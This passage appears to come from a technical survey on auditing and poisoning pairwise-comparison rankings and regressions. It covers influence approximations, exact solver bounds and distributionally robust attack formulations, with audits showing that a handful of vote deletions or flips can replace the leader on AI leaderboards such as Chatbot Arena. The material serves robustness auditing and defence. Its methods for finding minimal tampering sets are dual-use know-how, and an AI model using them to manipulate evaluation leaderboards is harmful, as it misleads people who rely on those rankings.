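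(e_A − e_B)ᵀ K† (e_i − e_j) · r_ij,

where e_A is a column with a one in A's place and zeros elsewhere. The last factor is the vote's residual. The rest measures how strongly a comparison of i with j bears on the gap between A and B. An upset has a large residual, but it matters to the lead only if this other factor is large too.

AMIP can miss records that pull the fit so strongly that their own residuals almost vanish. Huang, Burt and colleagues added one point about a million units away from 1,000 others, which changed the fitted slope from about −1 to about +1. AMIP missed it because the fitted line ran almost exactly through it. In another test, ten outliers together reversed the slope, and even a method that computes each single removal exactly failed, because removing one outlier changes little while the other nine remain. In rankings, AMIP can also miss a vote that is an item's only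 connection to the rest. The ranker fits that vote perfectly, so AMIP gives it no influence, but deleting it leaves the item's score undetermined.

A greedy method removes the most influential record, refits and repeats. It passed all the tests that Huang, Burt and colleagues built from natural-looking data, but it can fail. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which the most influential single point is not among the best three to remove. The greedy method removes that point first and never puts it back, so it cannot find the best set of three.

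### Audits of leaderboards

The two audits of Bradley–Terry leaderboards use approximations of this kind. Huang and colleagues checked about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. The table gives the number of changes each group found sufficient to replace the leader.

| Data | Votes | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
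|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by language models | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The groups agree on three datasets and differ tenfold on WebDev Arena. Their treatment of ties may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues follow Chatbot Arena in counting a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two wins. But Oyarhoseini and colleagues' figure of 179 deletions also looks too high beside the 12 flips in the same row. That is about 15 deletions per flip, while they needed between one and a half and two on every other dataset. Their search probably missed a smaller set of deletions.

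Oyarhoseini and colleagues label a leaderboard "robust" to a kind of tampering if their search finds no successful change within 5% of the votes, but this does not guarantee that none exists. They also tried a stricter definition of success, in which the challenger's confidence interval must lie entirely above that of the model it overtakes. Meeting this definition took 13 times as many changes on average, but several datasets were still not robust.

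### Exact and certified audits of regressions

*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) uses the solver Gurobi on the removal problem. The programme keeps as many records as possible, subject to the least-squares equations for the remaining records and to the chosen coefficient being zero or less. These equations multiply the yes-or-no variables for whether each record is kept by the coefficients, just as the equations for a ranking multiply counts by scores.

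| Study | Records | Coefficients | Gurobi's lower and upper bounds | Best bounds from any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico | 16,560 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 exactly |
| Microcredit in Bosnia | 1,195 | 2 | 13 and 13 | 13 exactly |
| Minimum wage and jobs | 384 pairs | 4 | 6 and 10 | 10 exactly |
| Synthetic data | 1,000 | 4 | none and 409 | 102 and 409 |
| Incarceration in the American South | 504 | 48 | none and 28 | none and 28 |
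| Political freedom and reported growth | 3,895 | about 210 | none and 110 | 29 and 110 |

The number of coefficients limits the solver more than the number of records does. It solved seven microcredit studies in about two and a half minutes, including the one with 16,560 records, but found no useful lower bound for the incarceration study, which has only 504 records. On 156 small regressions from the Boston housing data, its upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other in more than 90% of cases. The earlier method of Moitra and Rohatgi achieved this in fewer than 10%.

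Allowing fractions of records helped even when the final answer had to consist of whole records. On the incarceration data, Freund and Hopkins rounded a fractional solution and found a set of 28 records within seconds. When they required whole records from the start, the solver took more than half an hour to find a set of 187. The original study had reported that reversing its result would take at least 19% of the data, or 97 records, but that figure came from AMIP, which gives only an upper bound on the smallest number needed. Solvers can also return wrong answers. On one microcredit study, Gurobi returned removing nothing as the optimal solution, and it gave the right answer only after the researchers required it to remove at least one record.

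Special structure can make the problem easy. In the minimum-wage study, Gurobi had not closed the gap between its upper and lower bounds after 30 minutes, but a method written for that type of comparison found the answer in less than a second. If a regression on a single yes-or-no treatment estimates a positive effect, the best records to remove are the treated ones with the highest outcomes and the untreated ones with the lowest. The analyst sorts each group by outcome and tries every way of dividing the removals between the two groups.

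Konrad and Kuschnig have an exact method for a single coefficient after adjustment for the other variables. The effect of removing a set S is then a ratio, W(S)/G(S), where

W(S) = Σ x_i r_i over the removed records, and G(S) = Σ x_i² over the records that remain.

Here x_i is the adjusted variable and r_i the residual. The method starts with a guess η at the largest ratio and gives each record the score x_i r_i + η x_i². It takes the k records with the highest scores, computes their ratio and uses it as the next guess. When the set stops changing, it has the largest ratio of any set of size k. Each round takes time proportional to the number of records, whereas checking every set of ten out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. The guarantee assumes that removing records leaves the adjustments for the other variables unchanged. In a ranking, deleting votes also changes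 the scores of the other items, so the method would only suggest a set of votes to check by refitting.

The lower bound of 29 in the last row comes from the method in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024). It separately bounds the first-order effect of removing records, which AMIP also uses, and the higher-order effects, which AMIP ignores, over all sets of a given size. The bound is valid for any data and took 25 seconds to compute here. For a regression from a cash-transfer programme with 4,543 records, the lower and upper bounds were both five. For a regression from a health-insurance experiment with 23,361 records, they were 40 and 149. The main obstacle is memory use, which grows with the square of the number of records. About 23,000 records took up to 52 gigabytes, so the Chatbot Arena votes would need roughly 300 gigabytes. The method is also for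 least squares, not Bradley–Terry, and the paper tests it on economic data, not votes.

If removing a few records reverses a result, that does not show that anyone tampered with the data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves that removing a small share of the records barely moves a least-squares fit if the records are independent, contain few extreme values and vary enough in every direction. In the cash-transfer data, many of the influential records had outcomes five or ten standard deviations above the average. With the Huber loss, which gives less weight to large residuals, reversing the results took two to six times as many removals. Votes cannot have such extreme outcomes, since each is a win or a loss, so fragile leaderboards must have other causes, such as related votes, too few comparisons between some items or a near-tie at the top. A near-tie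 is enough by itself, because a tiny change in the scores can then change the leader.

### An earlier bound through a saddle point

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already paired an attack with an upper bound. They consider a classifier trained on n clean records and εn poisoned ones, after a defender has discarded everything outside a feasible set F. The aim is to bound the worst test loss. They approximate the test loss by the training loss on the clean records, then add the loss on the poisoned records, which cannot lower the total because losses are never negative. They also assume that the defender's filter has little effect on the clean data. This leaves

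M = maximum over poisoned sets in F of the minimum over θ of (1/n) · L(θ; clean and poisoned records).

Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives an upper bound on M, namely the smallest value over θ of

U(θ) = (1/n) · L(θ; clean records) + ε · (largest loss of any single point in F).

For a fixed model, the worst attack puts every poisoned record at the same point, just as the worst attack on a ranking adds votes on the line with the largest squared residual. The problem has the same min-max form as the static problem for rankings. U is convex in θ whenever the loss is, even if F contains only separate points.

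The algorithm alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce the loss. Each model it produces gives an upper bound on M, and the points it collects form an attack that gives a lower bound. With a suitable learning rule, the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned records grows. But M bounds the test loss only if the approximations hold, so the certificate is weaker than one that is sound in Sosnin and colleagues' sense.

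Word counts must be whole numbers, so finding the worst document is an integer quadratic programme. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the whole-number requirement when computing the upper bound but kept it for the attack. The solver Gurobi could find approximate solutions for the Enron spam data, which has 5,166 distinct words, but not for the IMDB film reviews, which have 89,527. For IMDB, they instead randomly rounded the fractional solution to whole numbers. The resulting attack raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data. On both text datasets, a large gap remained between the attack and the upper bound.

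They ignored such restrictions in their image experiments. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the work among earlier evaluations that produced invalid poisoning points. It compares several attacks, again with 3% poisoned data but no filter, and finds that vulnerability depended mostly on the dataset. The error rose by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 on Enron.

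Steinhardt and colleagues also studied a defender who estimates the filter's limits from the poisoned data. The tamperer can then shift the limits, and the worst attack is no longer concentrated at one point. To make the problem manageable, they treated the poisoned records as a probability distribution, allowing even distributions that no whole number of records could produce. Ma and colleagues later treated votes in a similar way.

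### Choosing a method

An analyst should first check whether sorting can solve the problem. It works for the loss at fixed scores, for flips that unseat the leader when every pair has the same number of votes, and for regressions on a single yes-or-no treatment. Sorting is exact and fast enough for very large datasets, so these cases don't need a general solver.

Otherwise the choice depends on whether the analyst needs an attack, a bound or both. A greedy search followed by a refit is usually enough to show that a result is fragile, and it can handle tens of thousands of votes. Starting the search from several sets of records guards against some of its failures. A mixed-integer solver can rule out every attack within a budget for a regression with two or three coefficients and thousands of records, or for a gradient-trained linear model with about a hundred records and a handful of changes.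 For least-squares regressions with more coefficients and up to about 30,000 records, the method of Rubinstein and Hopkins is the better choice. An analyst who needs both should report the attack and the bound together, since the gap between them shows how much remains unknown.

A ranking of 64 models with unequal vote totals falls outside these limits if the ranker retrains and the harm is a change of leader. The searches find attacks on it in minutes, but none of the methods above has produced a lower bound on the number of votes required. To get a guarantee, the analyst must use an easier measure of harm, such as the loss, or a looser description of what the tamperer can do.

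## Replacing the integer budget with a set of distributions

*Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the tamperer more loosely. Dividing the counts by M, the total number of votes, gives the frequencies p, which the tamperer may change to any frequencies q within a radius α of p. This radius limits the tampering in place of the caps b and l.

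Replacing the integer budget with a set of distributions removes the requirement of whole votes and loosens the cap on each ordered pair. The entry for one pair may change a great deal if the others change little.

Using frequencies also removes the total number of votes from the problem. Doubling every count would leave the frequencies, and therefore the least-squares scores, unchanged, although the cap b might forbid it. Ma and colleagues limit the total separately with a "maximum toxic dosage" κ, which allows at most (1 + κ) times the original number of votes.

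The tampered data must still stay close to the original data. Ma and colleagues say that a carefully chosen radius can keep the tampered counts within the old caps, but they give no formula for choosing it.

The caps do have a direct translation. If the total stays fixed, the cap b becomes

½ Σ |q_ij − p_ij| ≤ b/(2M).

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, which here is the share of votes that moved from one line to another. The cap l becomes |q_ij − p_ij| ≤ l/M. Both limits are linear, so this is the original problem without the whole-number requirement. If the scores are fixed and there is no cap per line, the worst distribution moves votes from the lines with the smallest squared residuals to the line with the largest, as the greedy rule does. Kuhn and colleagues connect total variation to a standard model in robust statistics, in which a fixed share of the records comes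 from an arbitrary source.

Ma and colleagues use two other distances, which lead to simpler formulas but describe the tamperer's budget less faithfully.

### The chi-squared ball

The chi-squared divergence of q from p, in the form that Ma and colleagues use, is

D(q, p) = ½ Σ p_ij (q_ij/p_ij − 1)².

For each ordered pair, the chi-squared divergence D(q, p) takes the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, subtracts one, and squares the result. It then averages these squares, weighting each pair by its old frequency, and halves the average. The chi-squared ball contains every q with D(q, p) ≤ α. Kuhn and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so the same ball has radius 2α in their notation.

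With the scores fixed, the worst case in this ball has a formula. Write f_ij for the squared residual of each ordered pair at the original scores, μ for the mean of f under p, and V for its variance. The mean μ is the loss divided by M. Since p and q both add up to one, the tampering raises the mean by

Σ (q_ij − p_ij) f_ij = Σ p_ij (q_ij/p_ij − 1)(f_ij − μ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products like this cannot exceed the product of two square roots, here

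√(Σ p_ij (q_ij/p_ij − 1)²) · √V.

The first root is at most √(2α) for any q in the ball. The worst-case mean is therefore

μ + √(2αV),

and the tamperer reaches it by choosing

q_ij = p_ij · (1 + √(2α/V) · (f_ij − μ)).

Pairs with above-average squared residuals gain votes, and the others lose them. The formula is exact as long as no frequency turns negative. For a larger radius it still gives an upper bound, but the tamperer cannot reach that bound because a line's votes cannot fall below zero.

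In the earlier worked example, each pair has ten votes, with A ahead of B by 8 to 2, B ahead of C by 7 to 3 and A ahead of C by 9 to 1. The mean squared residual is 0.618 and its variance is 0.766. The formula is exact up to a radius of about 1.06. At a radius of 0.463, the worst-case mean is 1.46, or a loss of 43.8 over thirty votes, up from 18.5.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) applies the same link between worst cases and variance to statistical estimation. A learner who minimises the worst case over a chi-squared ball accepts a slightly higher average loss in return for a lower variance. Here the analyst instead uses the same formula to find the q that produces the worst case.

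The chi-squared ball can only reweight existing votes, which is a serious limitation when some pairs have none. If p_ij is zero, the ratio q_ij/p_ij is infinite for any positive q_ij, so no ball of any size contains a distribution that gives the pair a vote. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes the general point that such sets leave out every distribution with weight where the data have none. But a tamperer can invent the first vote between two items, and on a large leaderboard many pairs may never have been compared. The worst case in the ball is then not an upper bound on what the tamperer can do.

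Swapping p and q in the definition gives what Kuhn and colleagues call the Neyman ball, which removes this gap because the distance stays finite when a pair with no votes gains some. But the distance becomes infinite if a pair loses its last vote, so the tamperer can no longer delete every vote on a line.

### The Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand to move from each place to each other place, and each move has a cost per unit of sand that depends on where it starts and ends. The transport cost between the distributions is the lowest total cost of any plan. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the transport cost when the cost per unit is the squared distance between the two places.

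To apply this to votes, the analyst can treat each ordered pair as a location and assign a cost to each move between locations. If every move has a cost of one, the transport cost is the share of votes moved, which is again the total variation distance. An analyst who thinks a flip is easier than a vote on a new pair can give the flip a lower cost. Votes can move to a pair that had none if the move has a finite cost.

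Kuhn and colleagues report that some worst-case distribution has at most one more point than the data. So in this version, with the scores fixed and each of the M votes counted as a point, at most one vote has to be split between two destinations. The others move whole or stay where they are.

Ma and colleagues define their distribution over numbers instead of ordered pairs. They put a weight of 1/N at each of the N frequencies, so the weight for "A beats C" sits at 0.3 and the weight for "C beats A" at 0.033. Tampering moves the weights along the number line, but each keeps the label of its ordered pair. Moving a weight from p_ij to q_ij covers a distance of |p_ij − q_ij|.

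In principle a grain could spread over several positions, but the tamperer gains nothing from this. The loss depends only on a grain's average position, and squared distances make spreading more expensive than moving the whole grain to that average. The worst distribution is therefore just a new list of frequencies, and the ball reduces to a limit on the mean squared change:

(1/N) Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² ≤ α.

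The paper defines its ball by limiting the Wasserstein distance to α, which would limit the mean squared change to α². But its later calculations limit the mean squared change to α, so that is the better reading.

A pair with no votes has a count of zero, and raising that count adds as much to the distance as an equal increase for any other pair. The ball therefore includes tampering that adds votes to pairs that had none, which the chi-squared ball leaves out.

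However, the transport cost does not force the new frequencies to add up to one. At a radius of 0.0093, the worst loss in the example is 40.5 with this constraint and 51.0 without it. The higher figure comes from a list with about 13 extra votes. Ma and colleagues bring the sum back to one only after solving for the scores, when they compute the tampered frequencies.

Taken literally, their chi-squared ball also starts from N equal weights and would reweight the terms p_ij f_ij instead of the squared residuals f_ij. In the example, the largest term belongs to "C beats B", which has three votes, although the single vote for "C beats A" has a much larger squared residual. The calculations in this section use the chi-squared ball around p, because an analyst can turn the frequencies in that ball into votes. Under both readings, a pair with no votes adds nothing to the loss, however much weight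 it receives.

### Why the two problems use different sets

Ma and colleagues choose between the two balls for computational reasons. They use the chi-squared ball for the dynamic problem because it makes the tamperer's problem convex. For the static problem, where the scores are unknown, they use the Wasserstein ball because it turns the whole min-max problem into a single regression with an added penalty. They say that the chi-squared divergence "will not help to simplify" the static problem.

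The worst-case loss is convex in the scores with either ball, as it was with the caps, so a standard solver could solve the static problem with either. The Wasserstein ball's only advantage is a neater formula.

The choice also makes the two attacks hard to compare, because they now differ in what the tamperer may change as well as in what the tamperer knows. Only the static attack can put votes on an empty line. Ma and colleagues test both attacks at the same seven radii, but the same value of α represents very different amounts of tampering in the two balls.

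### Turning a radius into votes

Suppose a tamperer moves k of the M votes from one ordered pair to another. Two frequencies change by k/M each and the rest stay the same, so the mean squared change is

α = 2k²/(N M²).

In the example, N is 6 and M is 30, so moving five votes between any two lines needs a Wasserstein radius of about 0.0093. Adding five votes for "C beats A" needs a radius of only 0.0040, and deleting five votes for "A beats C" needs 0.0042.

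The chi-squared ball charges different prices for different lines. Moving k votes needs a radius of

α = (k²/(2M)) · (1/w_from + 1/w_to),

where w_from and w_to are the original counts on the two lines. Moving five votes from "A beats C" to "C beats A" needs 0.463, mostly because "C beats A" starts with a single vote. Moving five from "A beats B" to "B beats A" needs only 0.260. A chi-squared ball with a radius of 0.0093 would allow the first of these moves for just 0.7 of a vote.

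The smallest ball that contains one plan also contains many others. The table compares three balls, each just large enough to allow five votes to change from "A beats C" to "C beats A". For each ball, it lists the worst distribution at the original scores and the order after the ranker refits.

| Ball | Radius | Votes moved in the worst case | Loss at original scores | Order after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
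| Total variation | 0.167 | 5.0 | 35.9 | A first, B and C tied |
| Wasserstein, with frequencies adding up to one | 0.0093 | 7.9 | 40.5 | A, B, C |
| Chi-squared | 0.463 | 10.8 | 43.8 | C, B, A |

The total variation ball gives exactly the loss that the best whole-vote plan achieves with five flips. The other two balls allow the tamperer to move more votes by spreading small changes over many lines. The chi-squared worst case reverses the whole ranking, but it moves more than ten votes. An analyst who took the chi-squared radius to mean "five votes" would greatly overestimate how fragile this ranking is.

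For the Wasserstein ball, the gap grows with the number of items. A ball just large enough to include moving k votes between two lines can also include changes that move k√(N/2) votes in total, spread evenly over all N lines. With 64 models, this is 45 times as many votes. Three flips, the number that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found sufficient to replace the leader on Chatbot Arena, correspond to a radius of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². A ball of that size can also include a distribution that moves up to 135 votes by changing each line by about 0.07 of a vote, which no tamperer could do.

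By the same formula, the largest share of the votes that can move between two lines at a given radius is √(Nα/2). The table gives this share for the seven radii that Ma and colleagues test, assuming the line that loses votes has at least that share.

| Radius α | 3 items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5% | 2.1% | 22% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.7% | 6.7% | 70% |
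| 10⁻³ | 5.5% | 21% | no limit |
| 10⁻² | 17% | 67% | no limit |
| 10⁻¹ | 55% | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the ball contains every possible list of frequencies, which happens once α reaches 2/N. With 100 items, four of the seven radii do not restrict the tamperer, and even the smallest would allow 7% of the votes to move between two lines. The radius also depends on how many pairs the analyst lists. Adding a fourth item with no votes to the three in the example would double N to 12 and reduce the radius for the same five-vote move to 0.0046.

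A defender who wants a guarantee needs a ball that contains every permitted plan. For plans that keep the total number of votes fixed, the sum of squared changes is largest when the tamperer uses the whole budget on two lines, so a Wasserstein radius of b²/(2NM²) is always enough. If the cap per line, l, is less than b/2, a smaller radius of lb/(NM²) suffices. The worst loss in a ball of this size is an upper bound, though the table of three balls suggests that it may be loose. No chi-squared radius gives the same guarantee if even one pair has no votes.

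Researchers who use DRO as a defence often choose the radius in other ways. *TPO* (2026) trains language models on preference pairs after flipping 10% to 40% of them. It tries radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and keeps the one that works best on clean validation data. This is sensible for training, but the chosen radius does not correspond to a particular number of flips. Statisticians usually choose the radius to allow for sampling error rather than tampering.

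A defender also has to centre the ball on the tampered data, because the clean data are not available. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) does this with a Wasserstein ball and derives guarantees for the trained model's performance on the clean data. The Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions, so a radius large enough to reach the tampered data from the clean data is also large enough to reach the clean data from the tampered data. The chi-squared divergence depends on the direction. The five-vote move from "A beats C" to "C beats A" has a divergence of 0.463 measured from the clean data, but 0.174 measured from the tampered data.

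### When the problem keeps its whole numbers

Dividing counts by M removes the whole numbers from the votes, but the decisions that the two sides make can still be discrete. If the ranker uses Kemeny's method, which picks an order directly instead of fitting scores, finding the best order against the worst distribution in a ball still means choosing among n! orders. When the radius is zero, this is Kemeny's original problem, which is NP-hard.

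In an interdiction problem, an attacker with limited resources chooses which parts of a network or system to disable, and a defender then makes the best use of what is left. The attacker's variables are integers, 0 or 1, because each part is either attacked or not. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025), in *Data-driven interdiction with asymmetric cost uncertainty*, study a version in which neither side knows the distribution of the defender's profits. Each side has its own data and guards against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around that data.

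If the attacker knows all of the defender's data and the ball uses a suitable measure of distance, the whole problem can be rewritten as one mixed-integer linear programme whose size grows only polynomially with that of the original. DRO thus replaces infinitely many distributions with a manageable number of constraints, but a solver still has to branch on the yes-or-no variables. Ketkov and Prokopyev note that interdiction remains NP-hard even with fractional attacks and known profits.

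The problem becomes even harder when the attacker does not know the defender's data. In one approach, the attacker prepares for the worst response the defender might make. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that evaluating this worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed attack. They solve two special cases with Benders decomposition, which alternates between a main problem and a smaller one that supplies new constraints. Their other approach assumes that each unknown observation lies within a known interval and uses a finite list of candidate datasets, but the resulting mixed-integer programme can be very large. The static ranking problem avoids these difficulties because both sides care about the same loss, which is convex in the scores and linear in the frequencies.

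The response to an uncertain event can also involve whole numbers. Zhang, Li and Han (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Integer Recourse*, consider problems in which someone sees the outcome and then picks the best response from a discrete set. They derive a convex problem that gives the exact worst-case average, but this requires a list of the possible responses. In one example, a retailer stocks seven products, and the cost of each follows one of six formulas depending on demand, which gives 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations.

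Few of the possible responses matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number needed is at most the number of random quantities, plus the number of limits on their spread, plus two. For seven products this bound is 17, and the worst-case distribution in their experiment used only 13. To find the right responses without listing them all, their method starts with a small set and adds more as needed. They also extend the convex problem to Wasserstein balls, so the need for a list does not depend on the kind of ball.

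Some problems of this kind have so far needed exact search. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Distributionally Ambiguous Stackelberg Combinatorial Games for Submodular Optimization and Camera View-Frame Placement* (2026), develops cutting-plane methods for games in which the defender must solve a combinatorial problem after each attack. Cutting planes are constraints that remove fractional or poor solutions without removing the best one. One test case is feature selection on breast cancer data, where the defender chooses which measurements a predictive model uses. The dissertation solves each game for a cautious attacker, who prepares for the least favourable distribution, and for an optimistic one, who counts on the most favourable. The optimistic version finds the defender's greatest weakness, which is what an auditor of a ranking wants to find.

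For least-squares rankings, allowing fractional votes makes the decisions on both sides continuous, so none of these integer difficulties arises. But a change of leader is still hard to compute, because frequencies multiply the unknown scores just as counts did. The earlier counterexample to convexity also still holds, because both of its datasets had 13 votes, and dividing every count by 13 turns them into frequencies without changing any of the rankings.

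## Solving the reformulated problem and recovering the poisoned data

In the static problem, the ranker minimises the worst loss over the Wasserstein ball, which limits the mean squared change in the frequencies to α. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) gives the general rule behind this limit: when the objective is linear in the uncertain quantity, the problem reduces to an ordinary min-max problem over a ball of vectors. With Euclidean distance, the worst distribution shifts every data point by the same vector. For a ranking, that vector contains N changes, one for each ordered pair.

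### From a min-max problem to a penalised regression

Ma and colleagues divide the loss by 2N, which does not affect the best scores. Write b_ij for half the squared residual, r_ij²/2. For fixed scores, the tamperer then maximises

(1/N) Σ q_ij b_ij, subject to (1/N) Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² ≤ α.

The standard way to handle the limit is to replace it with a price. For any λ above zero, consider

λα + (1/N) Σ [q_ij b_ij − λ(q_ij − p_ij)²].

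The penalty for changing the frequencies is at most λα inside the ball, so the largest value of this expression is an upper bound on the true worst case for every λ. Because the problem is convex, the best choice of λ makes the bound exact.

The price also separates the ordered pairs, which the limit had tied together. Each pair now has its own small problem: gain b_ij for each unit of added frequency and pay λ times the square of the change. The best change is

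q_ij − p_ij = b_ij/(2λ),

and it adds b_ij²/(4λ) to that pair's term. The upper bound becomes

λα + (1/N) Σ p_ij b_ij + (1/(4λN)) Σ b_ij².

Raising λ increases the first term and reduces the last. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

λ* = √(Σ b_ij² / (4Nα)).

Substituting λ* and writing b in terms of residuals gives the worst-case loss for fixed scores:

(1/2N) Σ p_ij r_ij² + √((α/4N) · Σ r_ij⁴).

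The first term is the ordinary least-squares loss on the clean frequencies, and the second is a penalty for the tampering. The tamperer's choice no longer appears in the problem, so the ranker only has to minimise the sum over θ. Because both terms are convex, a standard descent method finds the best scores.

### What the penalty does to the scores

Two items with a score gap of d have residuals 1 − d and 1 + d, one for each direction of the vote. Their fourth powers add up to 2 + 12d² + 2d⁴, which is smallest when d is zero. The penalty therefore pulls every pair of scores together, including pairs that nobody has compared.

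The penalty here acts on the residuals, rather than on the size of the coefficients as penalties in regression usually do, because the tamperer can change how many times each comparison appears but not the comparison itself. As α grows, the penalty outweighs the data and the scores approach a tie. Ma and colleagues describe this limit as the case where every possible comparison has the same number of votes, so no sensible ranking results.

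In the three-item data from the integer programme, A beat B by 8 to 2, B beat C by 7 to 3 and A beat C by 9 to 1. The robust scores for these data are 70% of the original scores at a radius of 0.001, 39% at 0.01 and 15% at 0.1. All three scores shrink by the same factor, so the exact static attack weakens the ranking but leaves the order as A, B, C at every radius.

### Squares in place of fourth powers

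Ma and colleagues write the penalty with Σ r_ij², but the calculation above gives Σ r_ij⁴. The squares appear in the theorem, the algorithm and the last line of the proof. One line earlier, the proof correctly gives the penalty as √(α/N) times the length of the vector b. Since b contains squared residuals, its length contains fourth powers.

The squares must be wrong. If every residual doubles, the loss quadruples for every possible list of frequencies, so the penalty must quadruple too, but the printed penalty only doubles.

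At the original scores of the three-item data with α = 0.001, the loss is 0.0515, and the penalty is about 0.0296 with fourth powers and 0.0186 with the squares in the printed formula. Scaled to the full thirty votes, the worst-case loss is 29.2, while the printed formula gives 25.2. The two penalties are equal at a tie, where every residual is 1, and the printed one is smaller everywhere else, so a defender who relied on the printed formula as an upper bound would understate the harm. The printed penalty also shrinks the scores much less. At this radius, they keep 92% of their size instead of 70%.

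The formula for the multiplier λ* has the same discrepancy. In the proof, λ* is proportional to the length of b, but the formula in the corollary that the algorithm uses contains squares.

### From robust scores back to votes

The tamperer can only submit votes, so the attack must turn the robust scores into vote counts. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues starts from the clean frequencies p. It finds the robust scores by gradient descent, computes the multiplier from them and uses it to find the worst-case frequencies. It then multiplies these frequencies by the permitted number of votes, (1 + κ) times the original total, and rounds the results to whole numbers. The ranker receives the altered counts and fits new scores as usual.

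On a laptop, the calculation took about 0.07 milliseconds for ten items and 200 milliseconds for 100. According to the paper, each gradient takes on the order of n⁴ operations, but n² is enough because each of the n(n − 1) residuals involves only two scores.

The step that recovers the frequencies contains another slip. By the derivation, each frequency should rise by b_ij/(2λ*), or r_ij²/(4λ*). The printed step maximises

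Σ [q_ij r_ij² − λ*(q_ij − p_ij)²],

which has lost the factor of one half in b. Its solution raises each frequency by r_ij²/(2λ*), twice as far as it should. Even with the correct multiplier, the mean squared change is then 4α. With the printed penalty and multiplier as well, it is 9.4 times α for the three-item data at a radius of 0.001.

The total number of votes also needs checking, because squared residuals are never negative and the derived solution therefore adds to almost every line and subtracts from none. The table shows the correct calculation for the three-item data at α = 0.001.

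| Ordered pair | Clean votes | Worst case | Rescaled to 30 | Nearest whole number | Rounded with total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 8 | 8.25 | 7.16 | 7 | 7 |
| B beats A | 2 | 3.21 | 2.79 | 3 | 3 |
| A beats C | 9 | 9.10 | 7.89 | 8 | 8 |
| C beats A | 1 | 2.66 | 2.31 | 2 | 2 |
| B beats C | 7 | 7.38 | 6.40 | 6 | 6 |
| C beats B | 3 | 3.98 | 3.45 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 34.58 | 30.00 | 29 | 30 |

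The worst case has 34.6 votes, although κ is zero and the tamperer is not allowed to add any. The printed algorithm has no step that corrects this. However, Ma and colleagues report that their static attack both adds and removes votes. The removals probably come from a step they mention when discussing running times, a projection onto the simplex (the set of non-negative frequencies that add up to one).

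Rescaling and projection both restore the total. Rescaling divides every line by the same number, which leaves the least-squares scores unchanged. Projection instead subtracts the same amount from every line and sets any negative result to zero. If nothing reaches zero, each item keeps its surplus of wins over losses, but each pair has fewer votes, so the scores spread out again. In the example, the ranker's new gap between A and B is 0.375 after rescaling, the same as in the robust scores, and 0.432 after projection.

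### The saddle-point test

An analyst can test a computed attack without access to the code that produced it by training the ranker on the worst-case data and checking that it produces the robust scores. It must do so because the two form a saddle point, meaning that the robust scores minimise the loss on the worst-case data, while those data maximise the loss of the robust scores.

Such a pair exists when the permitted frequencies form one closed, bounded convex set, because the loss is convex in the scores and linear in the frequencies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses Sion's minimax theorem to prove a similar result for its own ambiguity set, also assuming a convex set of parameters and a convex loss. Without such structure, moving second can be an advantage, as in some of the problems in *Decision-dependent distributionally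 robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*.

The same pairing occurs in statistics. In *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (2019), a statistician estimates a signal while an adversary picks the distribution from a Wasserstein ball around a normal distribution. The robust estimator is the ordinary Bayesian estimator for the least favourable distribution, which is also the worst case for that estimator.

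For rankings, the saddle point also implies that the robust scores fit the clean data no worse than a tie does. The robust scores minimise the clean loss plus the penalty, and the penalty is smallest at a tie. If they fitted the clean data worse than a tie, the tie would have a lower clean loss and no larger a penalty, so the robust scores would not be the minimum. The argument also works when the total number of votes must stay fixed. In that case, every vote contributes the same loss at a tie, so tampering adds nothing there, and the added loss is never negative because the tamperer may leave the data unchanged.

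At a tie every residual is 1, so the loss on the clean votes equals their number. To check the poisoned data, one can fit new scores to the poisoned votes and compute the loss of those scores on the clean votes. If this loss exceeds the number of clean votes, the poisoned data are not an exact solution of the static problem.

Suppose the clean votes are noise-free, so every vote agrees with the true order. Scores in the reverse order give every clean vote a residual above 1, so the loss exceeds the number of votes. An exact static solution therefore cannot fully reverse a noise-free ranking, however large the radius. This conflicts with the complete reversals that Ma and colleagues report for simulated data.

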